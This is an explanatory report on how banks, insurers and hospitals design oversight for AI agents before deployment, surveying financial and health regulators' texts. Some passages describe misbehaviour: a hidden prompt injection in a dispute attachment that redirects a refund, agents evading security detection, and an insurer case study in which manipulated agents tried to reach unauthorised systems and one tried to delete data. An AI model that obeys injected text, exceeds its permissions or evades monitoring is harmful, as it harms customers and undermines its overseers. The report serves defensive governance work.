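# Designing oversight for AI agents before deployment in finance and health care

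## AI agents that act on real systems, and why oversight is designed first

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Banks, insurers and hospitals are giving agents work that staff or fixed programs used to do, such as moving money, changing records and sending instructions. Oversight is how people decide what an agent may do, find out what it has done and step in when it goes wrong. The deploying organisation, which is the bank, insurer, hospital or other body that uses the agent, is responsible for the agent and its oversight. In this report, a supervisor is a public authority that oversees regulated organisations, and a reviewer is a person who checks an agent's work.

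In finance, agents are already common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Among traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, the share was 45%. These figures may well be too high, because firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own adoption. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, also warn that the industry has no clear definition for judging claims of adoption. The survey did not cover hospitals, and the figure for banks is a poor guide to adoption there.

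### One card dispute, step by step

Imagine a bank whose agent settles 2,000 card disputes a day, each with a refund to the customer. The bank is fictional, and so are its figures:

| Size of refund | Refunds a day | Average refund | Paid out a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 | 1,800 | $60 | $108,000 |
| $200 to $1,000 | 180 | $400 | $72,000 |
| Above $1,000 | 20 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| All refunds | 2,000 | $115 | $230,000 |

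The 20 largest refunds make up 1% of the cases and about 22% of the money.

In one of the 1,800 small cases, a customer might complain that a streaming service charged her $60 after she had cancelled, and attach the cancellation email. Software around the model combines the complaint, the bank's instructions for handling disputes and a list of available tools into an input. The model reads this and plans by writing out what to do next. It then produces a tool call, which is a request to another system to read data or do something. The first call requests the transaction from the card system. The model has no direct contact with that system, so the surrounding software passes on the request and adds the answer to the model's input. The model then plans again using the transaction data.

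A second call opens the attachment and a third looks up the customer's earlier disputes. The agent then calls the payment system to refund $60, reads the confirmation, writes a note in the case file and sends the customer a message. The loop ends when the model makes no further calls. The first three of the six calls only read data, so a mistake in one of them does no harm until something acts on it. The last three change the customer's balance, the bank's records and what she believes about her account.

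Nobody at the bank set that order of steps in advance, and another dispute might take four calls or forty. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

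Given the same dispute, a predictive model would return a score, such as a 93% probability that the claim is valid. A chatbot would return text, perhaps a decent draft of a reply. Either could be wrong, but a clerk normally reviews the output before anything changes in the customer's account. A bank can also link a score to an automatic action, such as blocking a card when the fraud score is high, but programmers choose that action and its trigger beforehand. An agent chooses the action, the amount and the order of steps while it runs.

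### Why permissions matter more than sophistication

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US national bank supervisor, judges an agent's risk by what it has authority to do as well as by the power of the model inside it. In *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners named after a 2026 executive order's term for artificial intelligence, the OCC wrote that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions "could present greater risk" than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

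The harm an AI model or agent can do depends heavily on its permissions, which are its technical rights to read, change or trigger something in a system. A drafting model with no permissions beyond its own text box can at worst produce a bad paragraph, which somebody still has to read and send. A rules-based agent with permission to make payments can repeat a faulty payment every time the faulty rule applies. A hospital could make the same comparison between a crude agent that can change medication orders and a far more capable model that summarises notes for a doctor.

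Agents also tend to have broader permissions than their tasks require. Suppose the fictional bank lets its dispute agent pay through an account with no upper limit because that account already exists. If the agent reads $2,500.00 without the decimal point, it sends $250,000, more than it normally pays out in a day. A better model would make this mistake less often, but a limit on the account would block the payment even when the mistake occurred.

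An agent's sophistication still affects its risk. The Financial Stability Board warns that agents may devise new ways to evade security detection, which software that follows fixed rules cannot do. A capable agent may use its permissions in ways nobody foresaw, which is a reason to grant it fewer permissions.

An agent can also be attacked through prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In the streaming dispute, the attached email could contain white text on a white background telling the agent to refund $950 to a different card. The model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's attachment as one run of text and has no dependable way to distinguish the two. A chatbot that followed the hidden line would produce some odd text, but an agent would make the payment unless its permissions or a check outside the model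 prevented it.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final version of the Financial Stability Board's report, published on 15 October. In the case study, a large life insurer found that testers could manipulate agents into trying to access systems the agents were not authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

### In the loop and on the loop

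Human-in-the-loop means a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means a person watches the agent at work and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. These definitions closely follow the OCC's, as given in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Other bodies define human-on-the-loop more loosely than the OCC does. In its June consultation, the Financial Stability Board defined it as intervention "periodically or only where necessary", and gave the example of a chatbot that alerts staff when it detects a frustrated customer. A bank whose staff checked the system once a week could claim to meet that definition, but not the OCC's, which requires active monitoring by someone able to stop a refund.

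In one of the board's case studies, a large international bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped to reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. This approach is workable partly because each rule the analysts review covers a great many payments. It would not save reviewers the same effort with the dispute agent, because each refund is a separate decision.

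In its final report, the board asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, The Express Tribune reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person will catch an agent's mistakes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises the claim, made in the European Union's AI Act, that human oversight is effective, because its proponents give no evidence for it. The paper also cites a 2020 warning by the legal scholar Riikka Koulu that the human in the loop risks becoming an "empty procedural shell". One form of this is rubber-stamping, or approving an agent's proposals without examining them.

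### Law, guidance and examiners' material

Banks, insurers and hospitals generally need a licence or similar authorisation to operate, and they accept inspection as a condition. The regulator can order changes and, in serious cases, withdraw the licence. These requirements still apply when an organisation hands a task to an agent, and a bank owes its customer the same legal duties whether a clerk or an agent settles a dispute.

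Authorities set out what they want from organisations in documents that vary considerably in how binding they are. Laws are binding. For example, the US Fair Credit Billing Act requires credit card issuers to investigate billing errors that customers report in time, and issuers that fail to do so can be penalised.

Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor considers sound practice, and an organisation may be able to achieve the same result in another way. The OCC (2026) issued such guidance on model risk management, the way banks inventory, validate and monitor the quantitative models they rely on, to replace guidance from 2011.

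An examiner's manual or framework is a step further from law. A supervisor writes it to help its own staff decide what to look at in an inspection. The OCC's November framework, for example, sets no enforceable standards, but Morrison Foerster advises banks that it gives insight into what examiners may consider. The Financial Stability Board's recommended practices are also voluntary, and the board has no power to inspect banks.

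In practice, guidance and rules can be hard to tell apart. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 model risk guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the statute that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that a text can carry the full weight of a supervisor's expectations whatever its label. A bank that ignores a document because it is labeled "guidance" may therefore learn at its next examination that its supervisor expected it to comply.

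### Why the design comes before the launch

Permissions, logs and approval points are part of the systems around an agent, and they are awkward to add once those systems are in use. Engineers can narrow a permission after launch, but first they have to work out which of the agent's tasks depend on it. A log covers only what happens after someone switches it on, so if the software did not record which attachment the model read before a payment in March, nobody can establish in June why the agent made that payment. An approval point needs a payment system that can hold a refund, a screen that shows the evidence, and reviewers with time to look at it.

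The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms design AI for human oversight from the start, as far as the technology allows. The measures it lists for agents include an identifier for each agent and an audit trail of its transactions. It gives no figures for the cost of adding these later, so the argument that building them in early saves money is based on how such systems fit together, not on measured savings.

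Speed is the stronger reason to design oversight first. Suppose a faulty update causes the dispute agent to send refunds to the wrong cards. If its 2,000 disputes are spread evenly over 24 hours, it will misdirect about 83 refunds, worth roughly $9,600, in the first hour. If nobody notices until a manager reads a report the next day, the total will be about $230,000, and an agent with a backlog could reach that total much sooner. The board considers real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as their use grows, and adds that agents' unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

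*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* distinguishes control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight in a narrower sense, which can happen afterward. A reviewer who reads yesterday's cases can find the misdirected refunds and perhaps recover some of the money, but only a control already in place when the agent acted could have stopped them. The difference can matter more in a hospital, where a patient may have taken the wrong dose before anyone reads the log.

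Designing oversight first has a limit, though, because an agent's behaviour depends on the cases it handles, and some of those arise only in use. For example, an airline might collapse and thousands of customers might file the same claim in an afternoon, or a supplier might change the underlying model without adequate notice, a risk that the Financial Stability Board also lists. The board accepts that some erroneous actions may become apparent only once an agent is live.

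A fixed limit handles unusual cases fairly well, because a payment system that refuses refunds above a certain amount will refuse them in those cases too. The agent's judgement is harder to predict. The bank can set that limit before launch, but it cannot know how the agent will interpret the airline claims until they arrive.

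## What financial supervisors expect before an agent is deployed

Financial supervisors have written about AI agents mostly in voluntary practices and in material for their own examiners. The duties that can cost a bank money come largely from older laws on lending, payments, personal data and computer systems. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which covers only some uses. Before launching an agent, a bank has to read both the voluntary material, which describes the controls in far more detail, and the law, which sets the consequences for the bank when those controls fail.

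### The US model risk guidance and its gap

In April 2026 the three federal bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines models fairly narrowly, as complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

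Agents are still subject to supervision, although a footnote in the agencies' guidance excludes them. In that footnote, the agencies also say that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The American Banker article on the guidance concludes that bankers must work out how to handle agentic AI themselves.

The guidance covers only part of the fictional bank's dispute agent. Suppose the agent uses a conventional statistical model to estimate how likely a claim is to be valid, and the estimate is 93%. The guidance covers that model, but not the language model that reads the complaint, weighs the 93% against the cancellation email and decides to refund $60.

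The guidance still shows what US bank supervisors regard as careful work. Validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected and describing where it fails, generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need forces a bank to start earlier, the agencies consider it sound practice to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. They also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

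Some of this applies easily to agents. A bank can appoint independent critics for an agent, as it can for a credit model. Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, is harder to apply. A bank can compare a fraud score with the claims that turned out to be false, but the dispute agent produces a sequence of tool calls, and it can reach the right refund after reading files it should not have opened.

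The guidance has little direct force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In another footnote, they say they may still act, but only on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore has no basis for faulting a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but may well act if an unvalidated model has put the bank's finances at risk.

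In April the agencies also planned to ask the industry "in the near future" for information about its use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### What OCC examiners may ask

The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, the framework for examiners, on its own in November. Its term "super intelligence" is misleading, because the OCC uses it for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The framework can therefore apply to a bank even if its AI systems are no cleverer than its staff. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative AI and agents because the April guidance already covers conventional models.

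The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and internal audit, under six pillars. Some components appear under more than one pillar, such as cybersecurity, which belongs to both control and resilience. The questions in the right-hand column are illustrations for the fictional bank and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it addresses | A question about the dispute agent |
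|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may carry out | May it refund a charge the customer did not mention? |
| Risk | The consequences of an unfit output or action | What would an hour of misdirected refunds cost? |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | What blocks a $950 refund to a stranger's card? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Who receives an alert at three in the morning? |
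| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failure | Who settles 2,000 disputes a day if the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did someone last test the refund limit? |

The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out, and almost everything in it is something a bank "may" or "could" do. A bank can still use it to anticipate much of what an examination will cover, including documentation. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the agent is for and what it is not for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. A bank that cannot produce this for a payment agent will probably face difficult questions from examiners, even though no rule requires it to use that list.

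The OCC tells examiners to look at how an agent adds to risks the bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. A bank can therefore infer that questions about an agent will come up when examiners review those existing risks. If the agent handles card refunds, a new AI committee with a long policy would be a weak answer unless the refunds department had also changed its own controls.

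Monitoring is another likely subject, and according to Morrison Foerster's summary, it may cover rare events that could do material harm as well as average performance. An agent that handles 2,000 disputes a day and is right 99.9% of the time still makes two mistakes a day. If both involve refunds above $1,000, they cost about $5,000 but would barely change a monthly accuracy figure.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, based on the consequences of a failure and how much authority the agent has.

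A bank that works through all sixteen components of the framework can still be found to have broken consumer law. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly, so a file that matches the November version may soon be out of date. The OCC examines national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. A state-chartered bank answers to other supervisors, who may ask similar questions but are not committed to this framework by the OCC's decision.

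### Brokers and FINRA

An agent that places trades or drafts investment recommendations at a US broker falls under FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, which writes rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission approves. In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority their user intended, and take so many steps that a firm struggles to reconstruct what happened. It also noted that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge needed for specialised industry tasks.

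In a report, FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to place a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA Rule 3110 is binding and, although it doesn't mention agents, requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. FINRA can discipline a firm whose system falls short, so a broker that lets an agent place orders without any means of supervising them could be disciplined.

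### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final text

The Financial Stability Board's June draft contains the most detailed list of agent controls from a financial authority, but the board cannot impose them. It described the draft's twelve sound practices as a menu for firms and said it did not intend to set an international standard. However, its members include the national authorities that supervise banks. The law firm Skadden's note *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the practices as likely to influence supervision and as consolidating expectations already emerging across major regulators.

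Sound Practice 10 of the draft regards human oversight as meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it asks firms to assess whether their overseers are effective. It describes several forms of oversight besides human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Under "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy an agent has and set its guardrails without following each case. "Contestability" gives customers a way to appeal. A stop control may shut an agent down completely or return its work to people in stages.

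For agents in particular, the draft's steps include the following:

- Firms define actions that an agent may never take, and others that need human approval at a checkpoint.
- They limit an agent's contact with outside data, systems and other agents until they are confident that it can interact safely.
- For payments, especially from customers' funds, they require human approval or two authorisations above a certain value, or keep the agent away from the payment system so that a person executes the transaction.
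- Testers try to push the agent outside its limits, and examine how it behaves with other agents both before and after launch.
- Firms record which tools and data the agent used, its reasoning at each point of decision and its own interpretation of success. They look for signs that it is reaching for more than the task needs.
- They investigate reviewers who approve everything, and also reviewers who override the agent so often that it may be pursuing the wrong aim.

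The draft's separate practice on cyber risk adds least privilege, which means giving an agent and any sub-agents only the permissions their tasks need.

These steps would create very different amounts of work for the fictional bank. If staff had to execute every payment, they would send 2,000 refunds a day and the agent would only prepare them. Requiring approval for refunds above $1,000 would affect 20 a day. Under the draft, firms may do either, and should choose according to the risk and materiality of the use.

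The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the board's view that firms may need another AI agent to help monitor an agent's intermediate steps. Under the board's draft, the firm and the individuals in it remain ultimately accountable, even where machines do most of the active monitoring.

The final text of 15 October kept twelve voluntary practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI through its life. DIGIT reported that the board added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. According to a Reuters report in the Express Tribune, the board also called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and added the risk-based triggers for human approval. Because the triggers are risk-based, a bank can let the $60 refunds through while holding others, provided it has decided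 beforehand what separates them.

The board also dropped a draft recommendation that firms using more and more agents adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents do not reason like people and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". For example, a bank can tell a new clerk to clear the backlog of disputes and rely on the clerk to know that the manager does not want everybody refunded, but it cannot safely assume that an agent will interpret the instruction the same way.

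The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large financial firms through three regional trade bodies, had asked for that deletion. In its response to the draft, it argued that firms should concentrate on accountability, traceability and risk-based oversight and stop framing agents as employees (GFMA, 2026). The board attributed its revisions to the consultation feedback in general, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents carry, so it is unclear how much GFMA's response influenced them.

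GFMA also objected to wording that implied human oversight in every case, because automated checks and alerts may work better than a manual review that adds nothing to a low-risk use. It argued that firms should judge oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step formally exists. The draft already took much the same position on "tick-the-box" oversight, so the disagreement on this point is narrower than the letter suggests. The triggers in the final text fit GFMA's argument for proportionate oversight, but the final text is stricter than the draft in calling for more intensive oversight of high-risk uses.

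GFMA also worried that supervisors would treat examples as expectations. A case study about a dedicated AI inventory, for example, might lead them to demand that every bank build one. GFMA has an obvious interest in lighter requirements, but its concern is reasonable given Skadden's view of the practices' influence.

GFMA's most useful criticism was that approval before deployment is insufficient for systems whose effective capabilities may change afterwards. It asked the board for more on continuous monitoring at run time and on auditing workflows with many steps. The draft did include monitoring of agents' tool use, but the criticism still applies to any bank that treats oversight as finished once it decides to launch. If a supplier updates the model behind the dispute agent in May, the bank's March tests were run on a different version of the agent.

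### The United Kingdom

On 23 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, published a page titled *Our approach to Agentic AI*. It sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. That audience is unusually broad. The FCA can inspect and fine the firms it authorises, but it has less direct power to enforce its expectations of the many technology providers and platforms it does not authorise.

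For authorised firms, the binding requirements come from rules that predate agents. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and monitor the outcomes they receive. If the fictional bank operated in Britain and its agent rejected valid disputes more often when customers wrote in poor English, the bank would have to answer for that pattern under the Duty. The harm is foreseeable, so the bank would be wise to test for it.

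The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks, applies five model risk principles, which it published in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and reducing the remaining risk.

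The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. Its definition is still based on a quantitative method, but it accepts qualitative inputs and outputs. A language model computes probabilities over words and returns text, so it can fit the British definition fairly well. A bank active in both countries might therefore put the dispute agent's model through independent validation in the UK, while the corresponding US guidance does not cover it.

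The PRA uses a supervisory statement to explain what it expects, not to set rules. It asks banks to assess themselves against the principles and can take up the gaps in its ordinary supervision. It also expects a senior manager to take responsibility for model risk, which connects the statement to the UK's regime of personal accountability. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board played down human approval as a remedy on its own and put overall accountability first.

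### The European Union

#### The AI Act and credit scoring

The EU's AI Act, which is backed by fines, imposes its main oversight duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, which would cover a lender's agent that scores loan applicants, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Settling card disputes is not on the list, so the duties would probably not apply to the fictional bank's agent, even though it moves $230,000 a day.

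Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A lender that builds its own scoring agent on another company's model can become a provider, in which case it must meet these requirements itself.

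Article 26 applies to the deploying organisation. A lender must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Banks can meet parts of the monitoring and record-keeping duties through the governance rules they already follow under financial services law. Article 27 also requires lenders to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it.

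National financial supervisors will generally enforce the Act for high-risk uses directly connected with financial services. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the higher limit applies to large firms.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date for the listed uses, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. A lender designing an agent now should design it to meet Articles 14 and 26, because on that timetable the agent will still be in use when they take effect.

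GFMA quotes a March 2026 opinion in which the European Central Bank called for the definition of high-risk AI to exclude generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, because people can readily interpret them. That change would exempt many conventional credit scores, but not an agent that uses a language model to read an applicant's bank statements.

#### Digital resilience

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. It has no specific rules for agents, but it governs the technology in a bank's systems, including any agent that works in them. DORA clearly covers the dispute agent, which the AI Act would probably not regulate.

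DORA makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. Firms must keep track of the systems that support their business functions and how those systems depend on one another. They must record, test, assess and approve changes before implementing them, including the connection of an agent to a payment system. They must also test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year and report major incidents to their supervisor. Financial supervisors can demand documents, inspect firms and impose penalties under national law.

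#### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such a decision where a contract with the person requires it, where the law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

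The Court of Justice of the EU widened this rule in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, both companies might have avoided responsibility for the automated part, because SCHUFA did not make the decision and the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

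Under the SCHUFA ruling, having a person review an agent's output may not be enough to avoid Article 22. If a loan officer almost always follows the agent's recommendation, a court may well treat the recommendation as the decision. The case concerned two separate companies, so applying it to an agent and a reviewer inside one bank would extend the ruling. However, European data protection authorities had already reached a similar view in guidelines finalized in 2018, which require more than token human involvement and a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

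Whether a card dispute reaches the threshold depends on the case. Refusing to return $60 probably does not affect most customers as significantly as refusing them a loan would, but refusing to return $2,500 to a customer who needs it for rent might. A bank would be prudent to offer human review of refusals that large before a court settles the question.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in a November 2025 consultation paper. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover AI agents, with a twelve-month transition period after MAS issues the final version.

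Under the consultation text, a firm's board and senior management oversee its AI risk. The firm identifies where it uses AI, keeps an inventory and assesses each use by its possible impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The result determines how strictly the firm applies controls on data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes. The dispute agent would score high on reliance because no person decides ordinary cases.

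MAS guidelines carry no penalties of their own, but how well a firm observes them may affect MAS's assessment of its overall risk. This gives firms a stronger practical reason to comply than the Financial Stability Board's menu does.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Force | What it means for an agent before launch |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable | Leaves agents out, but covers conventional models they consult |
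| OCC framework, November 2026 | Material for examiners | Indicates what a bank may have to explain and document |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on brokers | Requires reasonable supervision of what the agent does |
| Financial Stability Board practices | Voluntary | Offers detailed agent controls and approval triggers |
| FCA Consumer Duty | Binding on authorised firms | Requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers |
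| PRA model risk principles | Supervisory expectations | Can bring an agent's model into independent validation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding; date moved to December 2027 under the May agreement | Requires oversight for listed uses such as credit scoring |
| DORA | Binding now | Requires controlled changes, testing and incident reporting |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Binding now | Restricts significant decisions made solely by machine |
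| MAS guidelines, 2025 consultation text | Guidelines | Would require an inventory and controls in proportion to risk |

The authorities that address AI directly agree that controls should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, and that people should have real power to intervene in the most important uses. A bank that has documented its agent's purpose and limits, tested them and named the people responsible will have much of what any of these authorities is likely to ask for.

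Supervisors disagree most about what brings an agent into scope. The EU's AI Act bases scope on how a system is used, so it can impose heavy duties on a simple scoring tool and none on an agent with a payment account. The OCC puts more weight on the consequences of failure and on how much authority the bank has given the agent. The US model risk guidance and the PRA's principles both start from the definition of a model but lead to different conclusions about the same software.

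GFMA complains that such differences, which extend even to basic definitions, add cost and can create conflicting duties for international firms. A bank can avoid some of that cost by keeping one file on each agent and adding local requirements to it. But if a customer in Frankfurt has a right to human intervention, the bank still needs a trained person to provide it, regardless of what its examiners in New York have agreed to.

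## What health regulators expect before an agent is deployed

In health care, an organisation must first determine whether its agent is a medical device. The maker must show that a device is safe before selling it, and for riskier devices a regulator or an independent body examines the evidence. A hospital may deploy an agent that is not a device without outside review, although privacy law, professional licensing rules and the hospital's duty of care to patients still apply.

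Regulators decide mainly by what the maker intends the software to do. For three agents that a hospital might want, the likely answers are:

| Agent | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books appointments | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Drafts a clinical summary for a doctor | Probably exempt if the doctor can check it | Probably a device | A device if doctors use it to decide on treatment |
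| Renews prescriptions by itself | Probably a device | Probably a device | Probably a device that needs independent assessment |

A small change to an agent's software can affect whether it counts as a medical device. US law explicitly excludes scheduling software from the device rules, so an agent that only fills empty slots in a clinic is not covered. If the hospital also lets it ask callers about chest pain and decide who can wait three weeks, it is making a medical judgement and may become a device.

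### The FDA's test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from the device rules if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
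- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance on how it applies these conditions, revised in January 2026, is somewhat more lenient than the 2022 version. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

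The fourth condition matters most for the summary agent. If the agent writes that a patient's kidney function has fallen since March, the doctor needs to be able to open both test results and see the fall. A summary with links to its sources can probably meet the condition, but one that gives only a conclusion probably can't. The legal test does not depend on whether doctors actually open the links. The FDA also doubts that a professional has time to review anything independently in an emergency.

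An agent that sends a prescription renewal straight to the pharmacy fails the third condition, because no health professional receives a recommendation. The exemption therefore doesn't cover it, and it probably meets the definition of a device because it decides whether treatment continues.

### Why agents fit device approval poorly

Device approval works best for software with one stable function, such as finding possible tumours in a scan. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers describe the model, the data behind it, its performance in different groups of patients, how people will use it and how they plan to monitor it. This is fairly easy for a scan reader but harder for a renewal agent because, as with the bank's dispute agent, testing the final answers covers only part of its behaviour.

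Makers normally need new clearance to update a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which specifies changes in advance so that the maker doesn't have to submit a new application for each one. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes each change, sets out how the maker will test and release it, and assesses its benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

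Such a plan could work for some changes to a renewal agent. The maker might plan to add ten blood-pressure drugs, test the agent on 500 past cases for each drug, and release each addition only if the agent makes no dangerous errors. But if the supplier of the underlying language model replaces it with a new version, the maker may be unable to describe beforehand how the agent's behaviour will change. A new permission, such as ordering blood tests, may take the agent beyond its intended use, and the maker would then need a new application.

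The FDA has said little publicly about agents of this kind. A spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The statement included no separate route for agents.

### Access to patient records

US health privacy law applies to an agent whether or not it is a medical device. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital must generally limit its use of patient information to the minimum necessary for the task. A booking agent needs the patient's name, the clinic and the urgency of the referral, but not psychiatric notes. The limit does not apply when one provider requests records from another to treat a patient, so a renewal agent can lawfully draw on much more.

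HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to control access to electronic records and log activity in the systems that hold them. If the agent uses a doctor's login, its actions will be logged as the doctor's, so the hospital should give the agent its own account. An outside company that handles records for the hospital must sign a contract agreeing to protect them.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses rules derived from older EU directives, which let makers place much medical software in the lowest risk class and declare its compliance themselves. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, which would require independent assessment. It has already tightened the duty to monitor devices after sale, in rules that took effect in June 2025. In September 2025, it set up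 a national commission on AI regulation in health care, which was due to recommend a new framework in 2026.

The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers and the National Health Service (NHS) on products that existing rules don't fit well. It began in 2024, and its second phase included seven products, including software that takes notes during consultations. The MHRA uses the programme to learn what evidence to ask for, and taking part is not approval.

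In April 2025 guidance on note-taking software, NHS England took a stricter view of summaries than the FDA. It considered software that only transcribes a consultation unlikely to be a medical device, but thought software that uses generative AI to summarise one probably was. A company could therefore sell the same summary agent as exempt software in the United States but have to register it as a medical device in England.

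#### The hazard log and safety case

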